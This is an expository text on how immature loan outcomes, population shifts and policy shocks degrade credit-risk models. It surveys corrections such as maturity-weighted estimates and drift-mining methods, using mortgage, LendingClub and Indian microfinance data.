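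Waiting helps against short bursts. Khan and Sadaoui note that a new pattern must remain stable for some time before a detector can distinguish it from noise. But waiting delays the response to a real change, and it does not stop someone who keeps supplying false records. A lender can instead keep the old model running and have staff investigate each alarm before any retraining. This is easier if the alarm is separate from the learner. Ross and colleagues note that in card fraud, a change in behaviour may call for an investigation as well as a new model.

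## Unfinished outcomes in American mortgages

A lender that does not want to wait years for final outcomes can label loans using the defaults it has seen so far. It provisionally counts every loan that has not defaulted as good, including loans granted last month that have hardly had time to default. This makes recent loans look safer than they are, and the newest loans look safest.

Suppose a lender has four vintages, each containing one year's loans, and 10% of the loans in every vintage will eventually default. The maturity of a vintage is the share of its eventual defaults that have already occurred. If the maturities are 10%, 30%, 60% and 100%, from newest to oldest, the lender observes default rates of 1%, 3%, 6% and 10%. The newest loans are as risky as the oldest but appear ten times safer. The same effect can hide a real increase in risk. If 20% of the newest loans were going to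 default, the lender would observe a rate of 2%, which still looks better than the previous vintage's 3%.

Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026) proved in *Drift or Immaturity?* that provisional labels cause errors in methods designed to adapt to change. They then tested corrections on 4.2 million American mortgages.

### Why more data make the estimate worse

Lepski's rule, a family of adaptive methods, chooses how many vintages to pool. It starts with the newest vintage and adds older ones one at a time. It keeps the longest window whose average default rate agrees, within a tolerance, with that of every shorter window. The tolerance is a multiple of the averages' standard errors, so it shrinks as the lender collects more data.

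The table applies the rule to the four vintages as if defaults occurred at exactly the expected rates. It uses the multiple that Yin and colleagues use in most of their experiments, which is about 3 here.

| Loans in each vintage | Vintages the rule keeps | Estimated default rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1% | 10% |

With 100 loans per vintage, the lender has seen 1, 3, 6 and 10 defaults, too few to tell the vintages apart. The rule pools them all and estimates half the true default rate. With 10,000 loans per vintage, it correctly detects that the newest vintage has a lower rate than the others, but the rate is lower because those loans have had less time to default. The rule then discards the older vintages, whose outcomes are the most complete.

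The paper's first theorem makes this precise for Lepski's rule, a close relative of it and ADWIN, the alarm that drops old outcomes when they differ from new ones. Suppose there are N vintages of n loans each, all with the same eventual default rate p, and the two newest differ in maturity by Δ. Once the method's tolerances are below pΔ/4, it keeps only the newest vintage with a probability of at least

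1 − 2N exp(−npΔ²/134).

In the example this is at least 98% with 200,000 loans per vintage, and the table suggests that the collapse usually comes much sooner. The theorem also shows that when this happens, every longer window would have given a more accurate estimate. ADWIN's usual guarantee does not apply here because it requires a constant average outcome, and the average of provisional labels changes with age.

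Yin and colleagues simulated 972 combinations of default rates, timing and change. As the number of loans per vintage rose from 1,000 to a million, the median error rose from 54% to 80% of the true rate for Lepski's rule, and from 52% to 80% for ADWIN. Pooling every vintage without a test gave an error of 30%.

### Dividing by maturity

The repair is to divide the defaults seen so far by the number that the vintages' ages would lead one to expect per unit of default rate. For the newest k vintages, the corrected estimate is

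p̂ₖ = (S₁ + … + Sₖ) / (n(m₁ + … + mₖ)),

where Sⱼ is the number of defaults so far in vintage j and mⱼ is its maturity. With 1,000 loans in each of the four vintages, the lender has seen 10 + 30 + 60 + 100 = 200 defaults. The maturities add up to 2, so the estimate is 200/2,000, or 10%. Any shorter window also gives 10%, so the rule has no reason to discard the older vintages.

A young vintage still adds information, but less than a mature one. The newest vintage's 1,000 loans provide about as much information as 100 loans with final outcomes. An estimate from that vintage alone has a typical error of 3.1 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for an estimate from all four vintages.

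The corrected rule can also respond to real change. If the newest vintage is heading for 20% and each vintage has 10,000 loans, the rule uses only that vintage and estimates 20%. With 1,000 loans per vintage, it cannot distinguish the change from noise, so it pools all four vintages and estimates 10.5%.

A second theorem limits the error when default rates drift by at most δ from one vintage to the next. With a probability of at least 1 − α, the error is no more than

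20 × minₖ {δāₖ + √(p_max L/(nMₖ)) + L/(nMₖ)}.

Here Mₖ is the sum of the k maturities, āₖ is the maturity-weighted average distance in years from the newest vintage, p_max is the highest default rate considered possible, and L = log(2N/α). The first term is the error from using outdated loans, and the other two are the error from noise. Yin and colleagues also prove that, in typical cases, no method can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor.

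The factor of 20 makes the limit too loose for small lenders. In the four-vintage example, with no drift, a highest possible rate of 10% and α = 5%, the limit is 37 percentage points for 1,000 loans per vintage and 2.3 points for 200,000. The version of the rule with proven constants is also so slow to discard old vintages that it performed worst on small samples of mortgages. The experiments therefore mostly used narrower tolerances, which lack this guarantee but still converge on the right answer as the data grow.

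A lender has to estimate a new vintage's maturity from older vintages. Insurers face the same problem with claims that arrive late, and commonly use the chain ladder method. If 24% of the seven-year defaults in completed vintages occurred by age two, the method estimates a two-year-old vintage's seven-year total by dividing its defaults so far by 0.24.

An incorrect maturity causes an error that more data cannot remove. If the lender believes the newest vintage's maturity is 15% when it is actually 10%, its estimate of that vintage's default rate settles at 6.7% instead of 10%. In simulations where new vintages defaulted faster than old ones but the lender assumed the same timing, the median error rose from 29% with 10,000 loans per vintage to 50% with a million. With the right maturities, the median error fell from 11% to 1%.

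### Thirteen snapshots of Freddie Mac's mortgages

Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, publishes data on how its loans perform. Yin and colleagues took 200,000 of these loans from each year between 1999 and 2019. For each year from 2006 to 2018, they used only the data available at year-end to estimate the share of recent loans that would default within seven years.

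Adaptive windows failed on these loans, as the theorem predicts. With 10,000 loans per vintage, the uncorrected Lepski rule kept 2.9 vintages on average and had a median error of 79%. With 200,000 loans per vintage, it kept only the newest vintage and the error was 90%. Dividing by maturity lowered these errors to 64% and 50%, respectively. A window chosen with hindsight would still have had an error of 44%, so choosing the window better could have helped only a little.

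Another experiment trained logistic regressions to predict each loan's outcome and compared the predicted and actual default rates of the six newest vintages. To correct the labels, the researchers gave each loan that had not defaulted a probability of doing so later. Suppose a model puts a borrower's chance of eventual default at 10%, and the loan belongs to a vintage with a maturity of 30%. If the loan has not defaulted so far, the chance that it still will is

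0.10 × 0.70 / (1 − 0.10 × 0.30) = 7.2%.

The researchers then train the model with a target of 7.2% for this loan instead of zero, and repeat the calculation with the new model's predictions. They also tried a delayed-feedback model, a method from online advertising that estimates whether an event will happen and, if so, when.

| Labels used for training | Median error, 2006–2012 | Median error, 2013–2018 |
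|---|---|---|
| Provisional | 66% | 59% |
| Mature vintages only | 78% | 116% |
| Corrected with chain-ladder maturities | 49% | 26% |
| Corrected with maturities from a more elaborate model | 54% | 25% |
| Delayed-feedback model | 38% | 23% |
| Final outcomes, unknown at the time | 3% | 3% |

The usual remedy, waiting until loans have completed their seven-year outcome window, did worse than using provisional labels. At the end of 2008, the newest loans with complete outcomes were from 2001, before the housing boom peaked. Models trained on such loans predicted less than a quarter of the defaults that followed. By the end of 2013, the training data included loans from 2006 that had gone through the crash, and the models predicted far too many defaults among the safer loans made afterwards.

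The three corrections in the table cut the error by more than half after 2012, but by only 18–42% at the crisis snapshots. They relied on the timing of defaults in older vintages, which had not gone through a nationwide fall in house prices at the same age. Loans from 2005 to 2009 defaulted at an unusually high rate in their later years, so early defaults were a smaller share of their total defaults than the lender would have assumed.

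Much of the crisis error appears to have come from not knowing the future economy. Another of the paper's models estimates each loan's monthly chances of default and early repayment from its age, its features, house prices and unemployment. Its median error at the crisis snapshots was 51% when the researchers held the economic inputs at their average over the previous year, and 15% when they used the actual later figures. Lenders could not have had those figures at the time, and a correction based on past default timing could not have replaced them.

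Correcting for maturity mainly changes the level of the predictions, which matters to a lender that compares them with a cut-off. Within a single vintage, the correction hardly changed how the model ranked borrowers, and the AUC moved by at most 0.001.

Correcting each vintage as a whole leaves some errors in ranking because groups of borrowers default at different speeds. Suppose two groups both have an eventual default rate of 10%, but after two years their maturity, the share of eventual defaults that have already happened, is 30% for the first and 15% for the second. The lender has then seen default rates of 3% and 1.5%. Dividing both by the average maturity of 22.5% gives 13.3% and 6.7%, so the slower group still appears half as likely to default. In the mortgage data, provisional labels led to greater underestimates for borrowers with credit scores of 720 or more than for those below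 660, and the vintage-wide correction removed little of this difference. Yin and colleagues then tried estimating each loan's maturity from its own features, but this failed the test they had set in advance.

### Alarms about falling default rates

The researchers also ran ADWIN on the monthly default rates and counted the alarms it raised for a drop in the rate. They compared these with the 89 such alarms it raised on the final outcomes. They counted an alarm as false if the final data produced no matching alarm within six months of it.

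| Labels given to ADWIN | "Rate fell" alarms | False alarms | Missed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional | 120 | 15 | 0 |
| Corrected by the chain ladder | 78 | 3 | 6 |
| Also adjusted for house prices and unemployment | 73 | 4 | 16 |
| Also adjusted for each vintage's speed | 71 | 2 | 15 |

The correction cut false alarms from 15 to between 2 and 4, but ADWIN then missed 6 to 16 real falls. It had missed none with provisional labels, but this is less impressive than it looks, because immature data always make the default rate appear to be falling and 120 alarms are likely to coincide with most real falls. When each alarm could match only one real change, provisional labels led to 32 false alarms and one miss, and the chain ladder led to 9 false alarms and 20 misses.

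A lender that misses a fall in defaults keeps turning away some profitable applicants, but one that wrongly believes defaults have fallen may relax its cut-off and make loans at a loss. The second mistake can quickly become the more expensive one, because a default costs far more than a repaid loan earns.

Provisional labels can also delay the detection of a rise in defaults. For loans from 2005 to 2008, the Page–Hinkley test detected the rise in September 2006 with final outcomes, but not until December 2008 with provisional labels. With chain-ladder labels it did so in December 2007, and the year gained would have covered much of the crisis. However, this is one episode, and the more elaborate corrections gained no time.

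### Why a vintage's own speed is hard to learn

The chain ladder assumes that new vintages default on the same schedule as old ones. If new borrowers default sooner, the lender will mistake these earlier defaults for a higher default rate.

Yin and colleagues give an example in which half of all eventual defaults normally occur within five years. A normal vintage then has 23.6% of its seven-year defaults by age two. Suppose its seven-year default rate is 10%, while a newer vintage has a rate of 9% but runs through the same schedule 30% faster. By age two, 2.5% of the newer loans have defaulted. A lender that assumes the normal schedule would divide this by 0.236 and estimate a seven-year rate of 10.7%. It would conclude that the default rate had risen by 7%, when it had fallen by 10%.

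The lender can hardly distinguish the faster schedule from a higher default rate using the dates of the early defaults. On a graph with logarithmic scales, a higher default rate moves the curve of cumulative defaults up, and a faster schedule moves it to the left. These shifts look different only if the curve bends. In its early years the curve is almost a straight line, and moving a sloping straight line up looks the same as moving it to the left.

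The difference is tiny in the example. Of the defaults in the first two years, 37.4% fall in the first year on the normal schedule and 38.4% on the faster one. The lender would need nearly 10,000 of these defaults to separate the two percentages by two standard errors. If 3% of loans default within seven years, a single vintage would have to contain about 1.4 million loans to produce that many.

The paper calculates how much precision a lender loses by not knowing the speed, assuming it uses the exact timing of every default. At age two, the standard error of the estimated default rate is 7.6 times as large as it would be if the speed were known. At age four, it is 3.8 times as large. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, the lender would need 7.6², or about 58, times as many loans at age two to make up for the difference. These ratios depend only on the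 maturity and the shape of the curve, so they are the same for large and small banks.

For the newest mortgage vintages, the estimated factor was between 63 and 286 at the snapshots from 2006 to 2011, and above 200,000 at later snapshots. The researchers therefore adjusted each vintage's speed towards those of its older neighbours, but by their main test this did not significantly improve the mortgage estimates. In their patent data, where timing did change, using speeds from older groups helped once the change had lasted for some years but hurt at the turning point, which is where a lender facing an abrupt change would be.

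### A replication planned in advance

The mortgage results are exploratory. Before loading the full data, the researchers registered one main comparison, in which they expected their most elaborate correction to beat the chain ladder, but it did not do so convincingly. Three AI agents then audited the code and found that the recorded age of a loan restarts when the lender modifies the loan, so some defaults had entered the analysis before they happened. Fixing this raised the chain ladder's error at the crisis snapshots from 44% to 59%. The elaborate method then looked better, but it outperformed the chain ladder at only 9 of the 13 snapshots, and the two registered statistics gave conflicting results.

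Yin and colleagues therefore registered a full plan for two new data sets before downloading them. One contained 1.37 million loans backed by the US Small Business Administration. The other contained 3.9 million federal civil court cases, with settlement as the outcome instead of default. Correcting for maturity cut the error in predicted rates by 73% on the business loans and 91% on the court cases. These gains are much larger than those at the mortgage crisis snapshots, and they are stronger evidence because the researchers could not adjust the test after seeing the results. However, both gains were measured only against provisional labels, which are easy to improve on.

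Other mortgage findings changed in the replication. Corrected labels now reduced ADWIN's combined false alarms and missed changes, by at least 77% under the looser matching rule. Adjusting for economic conditions had helped on mortgages but made the forecasts worse in the replication. Estimating separate speeds brought no significant gain on either data set. The evidence therefore supports a simple correction more strongly than any particular refinement of it.

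### A change that loan files did not show

Maturity correction fills in missing outcomes, but a model can also fail because the features in its data no longer mean the same thing. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) studied such a failure in American subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit histories. Between 1997 and 2006, the share of these loans that lenders securitised, or sold on to investors, rose from about 30% to almost 85%.

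The researchers distinguish hard information, such as a credit score, from soft information that an outsider cannot verify. For example, a loan officer might learn that an applicant is about to lose a job or that an appraiser has inflated a house's value. A lender that keeps its loans has a reason to pay for this knowledge because it bears the losses. Investors can price a loan only on the hard information they receive, so a lender can sell a doubtful loan for the same price as a sound one with the same score. A lender that sells most of its loans therefore gains little from careful interviews.

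To measure the effect, Rajan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 267,511 securitised loans from 1997 to 2000, when the securitised share averaged about 35%. The features included the credit score, the loan's size relative to the house's value, the interest rate, the type of loan and how much paperwork the borrower supplied. They then used the same weights to predict defaults within 24 months on loans from 2001 to 2006, when the share averaged about 70%.

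| Year of loan | Actual default rate | Predicted default rate | Share of defaults not predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 16.0% | 12.0% | 25% |
| 2002 | 14.1% | 9.4% | 33% |
| 2003 | 11.9% | 6.9% | 42% |
| 2004 | 13.9% | 6.1% | 56% |
| 2005 | 21.1% | 6.4% | 70% |
| 2006 | 33.2% | 7.7% | 77% |

The predicted rate fell by half between 2001 and 2004, while the actual rate fell by only about an eighth. Borrowers' recorded features had improved, with the average credit score rising from 611 to 639. The figure for 2006 understates the failure because the data end in May 2008, so loans made after May 2006 did not have a full 24 months to default.

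Several other results fit the explanation. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios accounted for 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and 50% in 2006, as one would expect if lenders had stopped using other information. Errors were also larger for borrowers with little paperwork, for whom soft information should matter most. A model refitted each year underestimated the default rate on 2006 loans by 20.1 percentage points for these borrowers and 9.8 points for those with full paperwork. As a check, the researchers used earlier loans with little paperwork to predict defaults on similar loans from 1999 and 2000. The average error was about one percentage point and not statistically significant.

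Falling house prices account for part of the later errors. In the yearly refits, which pooled all loans since 1997, the default rate on 2006 loans was 15.1 points higher than predicted. Adding the actual change in house prices over the following two years reduced the gap to 6.1 points. For 2005 loans, it reduced the gap from 8.3 points to 4.9. Falling prices cannot explain the earlier errors, because prices were still rising during the first two years of loans made from 2001 to 2004.

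The evidence that securitisation caused the model's failure is weaker than the evidence that the model failed. The study has no figures on how many loans each lender sold, so it links one rising national trend to another. Interest rates could also explain part of the failure. The model predicts a lower risk of default for loans with lower rates, and each percentage point off the rate cuts the predicted odds of default by about a fifth for loans with full paperwork. Mortgage rates fell generally in the early 2000s, which would have lowered the predicted risk without making borrowers safer.

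Whatever the cause, correcting for maturity could not have repaired the original model. Its training loans had completed their 24 months, so their maturity was 100% and dividing by it would change nothing. The model's problem was that it omitted what loan officers had known about the borrowers they approved.

Suppose 200 applicants have the same credit score. Half have secure jobs and a 5% default rate, and half have insecure jobs and a 25% default rate, but their files do not record job security. One lender interviews them and approves all 100 secure applicants and 10 of the others, so 6.8% of its borrowers default. Another skips the interviews and approves all 200, so 15% default. A model trained on the first lender's files predicts a 6.8% default rate for the second lender's borrowers, because both groups have the same recorded features.

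Maturity correction could help the second lender detect the change sooner. If its new loans are half mature and 7.5% have defaulted, dividing by 0.5 gives the correct average of 15%. But a model refitted with this figure would assign 15% to everyone with that score, so the lender still couldn't tell the secure applicants from the insecure ones. To do that, it would have to start collecting the missing information again.

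In the yearly refits, adding loans up to 2005 cut the average error on 2006 loans from 25.5 points to 15.1. But the 24-month outcomes of the 2005 loans were not complete until the end of 2007, so a lender setting prices in 2006 would have had to rely on provisional labels for its most relevant data.

Rajan and colleagues warn that refitting on a longer history is likely to make the problem worse, because it mixes loans made under different incentives. The published version of their study, *The failure of models that predict failure* (2015), describes lenders as having an incentive to make loans that look good on the characteristics reported to investors, even when unreported characteristics point to a worse borrower. The 2009 draft recommends that anyone relying on default models watch for such changes in incentives and use especially cautious estimates until enough loans from the new period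 have reached their final outcomes.

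## Watching LendingClub's applicants before repayments arrive

A lender sees an applicant's features on the day of the application, long before it learns whether the applicant repays. It can therefore detect within weeks that different people are applying, but it can't detect a change in repayment from applications alone without assuming something about how repayment and the applicant mix change together. Several research groups have studied such changes in LendingClub's public loan records.

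### The population stability index

Lenders commonly compare the spread of scores among current applicants with the spread when they built the model. They divide the scores into bands and calculate the population stability index,

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e),

where e is the share of applicants expected in a band and a is the actual share. Suppose a lender set four bands to hold 25% of applicants each, and they now hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The bands contribute 0.070, 0.009, 0.011 and 0.137, so the index is about 0.23. That is just under 0.25, the customary alarm level.

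The index measures the size of a change but not its direction. Suppose the four bands have default rates of 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%, and each holds a quarter of applicants, so the average default rate is 7.5%. If the shares change to 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, from the safest band to the riskiest, the average falls to 5.2%. If they change to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% instead, it rises to 9.8%. The index is 0.23 in both cases.

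In *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023), Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues trace the alarm level to an example in a 1994 work by Lewis, who suggested taking no action below 0.10, investigating between 0.10 and 0.25, and considering a new model above 0.25. These levels are the same for any number of applicants, although chance alone produces an average index of roughly (number of bands − 1)/(number of applicants). With ten bands and 50 applicants, that average is 0.18. Potgieter and colleagues simulated how often a ten-band index reaches 0.25.

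| Applicants | Chance of an alarm if nothing has changed | Chance of an alarm if the true index is 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24% | 55% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 25% |
| 200 | under 0.01% | 4% |
| 500 | under 0.01% | 0.03% |

A small lender can therefore get an alarm from noise, while a large one almost never will. In *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* (2020), du Pisanie and Visagie ran a million simulations for each sample size, from 1,000 to a million applicants, with no change in the population, and the index never reached even 0.10. A conventional significance test, by contrast, would signal a change at an index of only 0.0017 with 10,000 applicants and ten bands, and a change that small may not matter. The lender has to decide how large a change would cost it money, because neither the 0.25 threshold nor a significance test measures that.

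The index also depends on the choice of bands. In an example from du Pisanie and Visagie, ten bands that should each hold 10% of applicants alternately hold 5% and 15%. The index is 0.275, but merging neighbouring pairs to make five bands reduces it to zero.

### When the index and the model disagree

Suppose the four bands still hold 25% of applicants each, but their default rates reverse from 2%, 4%, 8% and 16% to 16%, 8%, 4% and 2%. The index is zero, and it will stay near zero however many applications arrive. A lender with a 6% cut-off keeps approving the first two bands, whose average default rate has risen from 3% to 12%. If it earns $60 on a repaid loan and loses $940 on a default, its expected result per loan falls from a profit of $30 to a loss of $60.

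The index can also raise an alarm when the predictions are fine. In the job-tenure example, the long-employed fell from 80% to 40% of applicants, but each group's default rate stayed the same, so every predicted probability was still correct. With the two groups as bands, the index is 0.72, almost three times the alarm level.

A large index can also come from a change in what a feature measures. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a scorecard that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. A new lender then checks everyone's credit for a marketing campaign, which adds one enquiry to every file. The applicants are as safe as before, but the scorecard now rates many of them as risky. The index would also rise if riskier people had applied, so staff have to find out which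 has happened.

Shivogo (2025), in *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift*, tracked the population stability index in simulated loans, with 2015 as the baseline and 0.25 as the alarm level. By 2019 the index had reached 0.16 for income but only 0.017 for credit scores. Unemployment among applicants then rose from about 5% to over 15% in a simulated recession. If applicants are split into two bands, unemployed and everyone else, even that change gives an index of only 0.12, below the alarm level. The default rate rose from about 15% in 2015 to more than 23% in 2024.

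Shivogo mainly studied how to explain a model's decisions while applicants change. A common method, SHAP, divides a prediction into contributions from each feature, measured against a background sample of applicants. When that sample is old, the explanation compares today's applicant with the kinds of people who no longer apply. Replacing it with a sliding window of recent applicants gave the most consistent ranking of features from year to year. But consistent explanations don't show that the model is right, because an unchanged model would have given the same explanations if the relationship between features and repayment had reversed while the applicants stayed the same.

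### Choosing old loans that resemble new ones

A lender that finds a change in its applicants can retrain on the old loans that look most like the new ones. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring*, tried this on LendingClub loans. They used 247,276 loans from January 2018 to June 2019 for training and 29,409 from July 2019 to September 2020 for testing.

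Adversarial validation starts by hiding the repayment outcomes. The researchers labelled each old (training) loan 0 and each new (test) loan 1, then trained a classifier to tell them apart using their features. Its AUC was 0.968, so it could separate the two groups almost perfectly. An AUC near 0.5 would have meant old and new loans looked alike. The classifier also gave each old loan a probability, p, of being new, which measures how closely it resembles the new loans.

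Qian and colleagues used these probabilities in three ways and compared the results with a benchmark trained on all the old loans equally.

| Use of the old loans | AUC on the new loans |
|---|---|
| All loans, equal weight | 0.7237 |
| Loans from February 2018 onwards | 0.7256 |
| All loans, weighted by p | 0.7202 |
| Only the 75% most like the new loans | 0.7315 |
| All for training, but only the 40% most like the new loans for deciding when to stop training | 0.7327 |

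The best result was 0.009 above the benchmark, so the model correctly ranked about nine more of every 1,000 pairs of a defaulter and a repayer. Even this probably overstates the gain, because the researchers tried 20 cut-offs for each of the last two methods and reported the one that did best on the test loans, whose outcomes a lender would not yet know.

Weighting by p made the ranking worse, perhaps partly because it doesn't reproduce the new applicant mix. With equal numbers of old and new loans, the weight that does is p/(1 − p). In the job-tenure example, p is 1/3 for the long-employed and 3/4 for the others, so the correct weights are 0.5 and 3, which turn the old 80:20 mix into the new 40:60. Weighting by p gives 64:36. But when old and new loans differ as much as these did, correct weighting gives most of the weight to a few old loans, which makes the estimates noisy.

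No choice of weights can correct a repayment shift, because the old loans show only how people used to repay.

A high AUC from the old-or-new classifier does not prove that borrowers changed, either. Its features included each loan's LendingClub grade and interest rate. If LendingClub had changed the rate it charged for each grade, the classifier could have used the combination to tell old loans from new ones.

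The researchers also dropped every loan that was still being repaid, which left only 24% of the original 1.16 million. The loans had terms of three or five years, so the recent ones that had already closed were mostly early defaults or early repayments. For recent months, the test therefore measures how well the models ranked these borrowers rather than everyone who took out a loan.

LendingClub's loan files have a more basic limit, because they cover only applicants who received a loan. Suppose 250 people apply in each of four score bands, and LendingClub lends only to the safest two. If applications in the two riskiest bands triple, the index is 0.27 for all applicants but zero for borrowers. A stricter approval rule would change the mix of borrowers even if the same people kept applying. A lender should therefore calculate the index on everyone who applies, which outside researchers cannot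 do with these files.

### What kind of change LendingClub's loans show

Once loan outcomes are known, a lender can check what kind of change took place. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) designed such a check in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*. They trained three kinds of model on LendingClub loans from 2013 and tested them on loans from 2016, having decided beforehand what each result would mean.

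The recorded default rate rose from 15.6% to 23.3%, but the models ranked the 2016 borrowers at least as well as those from 2013. Models trained on 2016 loans ranked them only slightly better, with an average AUC gain of 0.013. But the old models' probabilities were wrong by 7 to 8 percentage points on average. Adding a single constant to each model's log odds removed 64–93% of that error, which is the pattern one would expect from a change in the overall default rate. The constant came from the 2016 outcomes, so a lender could not have made this correction when granting the loans.

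The rise in defaults may not mean that borrowers became riskier. The data leave out loans that were still open, which can inflate the default rate of recent loans. Suppose 160 of every 1,000 borrowers will eventually default. Partway through the term, 100 have defaulted, 330 have repaid early and 570 are still paying. The default rate among the closed loans is 100/430, or 23%, although the true rate is 16%. Shoeibi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the rise comes from leaving out open loans, because the files do not give the length of each loan or the date its status was recorded.

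They also tested whether their checks would have detected a shift in repayment, by changing some of the 2016 outcomes according to a rule. The checks gave a clear signal only when the rule changed 9.2% of the outcomes, and then only for one of the three kinds of model, so they could have missed a smaller shift.

Rahman and Tabassum's *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* uses the same public collection of loans to compare ways of maintaining a model from 2010 to 2018. It counts each retraining as five units of maintenance and each recalibration, which adjusts the probabilities but keeps the ranking, as one.

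| Policy | Average AUC | Average error in probabilities, in percentage points | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 2.6 | 9 |
| Retrain every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 2.5 | 45 |
| Update when features and performance cross set limits | 0.641 | 3.2 | 12 |

The last policy kept much of the gain in ranking at about a quarter of the cost of yearly retraining. It also had the smallest year-to-year changes in AUC and probability error, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Steadiness alone is a doubtful goal, because a model can be equally bad every year. The researchers chose the limits after seeing how features changed over the whole nine years, and assumed that each year's outcomes were complete before the next year began.

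Their rule has the same weakness as the stability index. It first measures how far the features have moved and does nothing if they have moved little, even if the outcomes show that the probabilities are badly wrong. In the four-band reversal, it would leave the failing model in place indefinitely. A lender could avoid this by letting poor outcomes alone trigger an update.

### Estimating the default rate from applications

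A lender can estimate a new default rate before any new outcomes arrive if it assumes, as Hofer and Krempl (2013) do in *Drift mining in data*, that the shares of future defaulters and repayers change but the features within each class do not. The new applicants are then a mixture of two known groups in unknown proportions, and the lender looks for the proportions that best match the applications.

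In the job-tenure example, 57.14% of defaulters and 81.36% of repayers are long-employed. If a share π of new applicants will default, the long-employed share should be

57.14π + 81.36(1 − π), in per cent.

When the overall default rate rises to 8.8%, this share slips from 80% to 79.23%. The stability index is only 0.0004, but solving the equation gives (81.36 − 79.23)/24.22, or 8.8%. With more feature values, the equations rarely agree exactly, and the method uses the least-squares solution

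π = Σ w(f − g)(b − g) / Σ w(b − g)².

For each feature value, f is its share among new applicants, g is its share among past repayers, and b is its share among past defaulters. The weight w is larger for values that are now common.

The estimate needs a lot of data because a large change in defaults comes with only a small change in the mix. With 10,000 applications and this one feature, the typical error is 1.7 percentage points, about half the rise the lender is trying to detect.

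The method worked well on Danish companies that owed money to the state. Krempl, Hofer and colleagues (2011), in *Models for Drift-Adaptive Scoring*, worked with two members of the Danish Ministry of Taxation, which was building an automated system for collecting public debts. They used the legal status, region and line of business of 58,039 randomly sampled companies to estimate how the share that would default in the following year had changed. The table gives the later share divided by the earlier one.

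| Years | Actual | Combined estimate | From legal status | From region | From line of business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 to 2007 | 1.87 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.76 | 2.00 |
| 2006 to 2008 | 2.81 | 2.82 | 2.72 | 2.69 | 3.04 |
| 2006 to 2009 | 2.54 | 2.52 | 2.73 | 2.21 | 2.61 |
| 2008 to 2009 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The combined estimates are very close, partly because averaging the three features happens to cancel out their errors. Legal status alone would not have shown the fall in defaults after 2008. The ministry also had data on every company that owed it money, whereas a lender can learn what defaulters and repayers look like only from the people it approved.

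Krempl and colleagues compared this "growth" model with a "transition" model, in which companies switch between repaying and defaulting while the overall mix of features stays the same. The growth model fitted the Danish data much better. But if the transition model had been right, the new companies' features would have contained no information about the default rate, so no method could have estimated it without outcomes.

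When the assumption fails, the method's estimate can be wrong. In the job-tenure example, if the default rate among long-employed applicants doubles and the mix stays the same, the method still estimates an overall default rate of 5.6%, although the true rate is 8.8%. If an advertisement lowers the long-employed share to 75% and each group repays as before, the true rate is 6%, but the method estimates 26%. A lender that relied on this estimate might stop lending to good customers.

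*Predicting and Monitoring Changes in Scoring Data* (Hofer and Krempl, 2015) tested such updates on bank-marketing data and found them sometimes misleading. It recommends checking how well each updated model reproduces the new applicants' features and using the one that fits best. With several features, this check can expose a false assumption, because no single default rate will fit them all. It can't do so with job tenure alone, because a default rate of 26% reproduces the 75% share exactly. It also can't detect a repayment shift that leaves the applicant mix unchanged, because the old model then fits the new applications perfectly.

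## Government actions that changed repayment at once

When a government changes the terms on which people repay their debts, lenders can learn the change point from the news, so they need no alarm and there is no detection delay. They still have to decide how much weight to give their old loans. They can't infer from the date alone how long the new conditions will last or whether their records still measure what they used to.

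### Andhra Pradesh's microfinance ordinance

On October 16, 2010, the government of the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh issued an emergency ordinance to restrain microfinance lenders, and it became law that December. Ghiyazuddin and Gupta (2012) trace the ordinance to a series of suicides that critics blamed on high interest rates, coercive collection and loans larger than borrowers could repay. Before the ordinance, lenders recovered more than 95% of what borrowers owed. *Access to Credit in Andhra Pradesh Post the Microfinance Crisis* (Ballem, 2018) puts repayment at 10–15% in 2011 and below 1% in 2012.

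Some borrowers could probably still have paid. *The Andhra Pradesh Crisis* (2011) describes clients who were willing to pay but whose loan officers had stopped visiting, others who were waiting for the government to clarify the rules, and others who took the chance to default. A year before that crisis, a local committee in four towns in neighbouring Karnataka ordered borrowers from one religious community to stop dealing with microfinance lenders. CGAP, a research body on finance for poor people, reports in *What Caused Mass Defaults in Karnataka, India* that default rates in some of these towns then exceeded 50%.

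A lender can learn little about a borrower from a default under these conditions. Suppose half of all borrowers are careful and default 2% of the time, while the other half are careless and default 8% of the time. The probability that a borrower who defaults is careless is then 8/(2 + 8), or 80%. If the ordinance raises the two default rates to 89% and 91%, that probability falls to 91/(89 + 91), or 50.6%, barely above the 50% share of careless borrowers overall.

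A credit file records a default but not the reason for it. The Indian newspaper Business Standard reported that microfinance firms had started sending their data to credit bureaus, and quoted the head of one firm, Trident Microfin, as saying that borrowers in Andhra Pradesh now had no choice but to go back to moneylenders. A scorecard fitted in other states, where past defaults did predict future ones, would have rejected almost everyone in Andhra Pradesh with a microfinance history.

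Nobody appears to have tested whether repayment records from before October 2010 still predicted how the same people repaid later loans. Such a test requires data on borrowers who received new loans despite the default on their files, which lenders can't collect if they refuse all such borrowers.

Which data a lender should discard depends on the type of loan it is considering. The change to microfinance in the state was lasting, so the earlier 95% recovery rate was useless for forecasting repayment of a new microfinance loan there. A bank deciding whether the same person would repay a different kind of loan should instead leave out the defaults after the ordinance, because the older records are probably a better guide.

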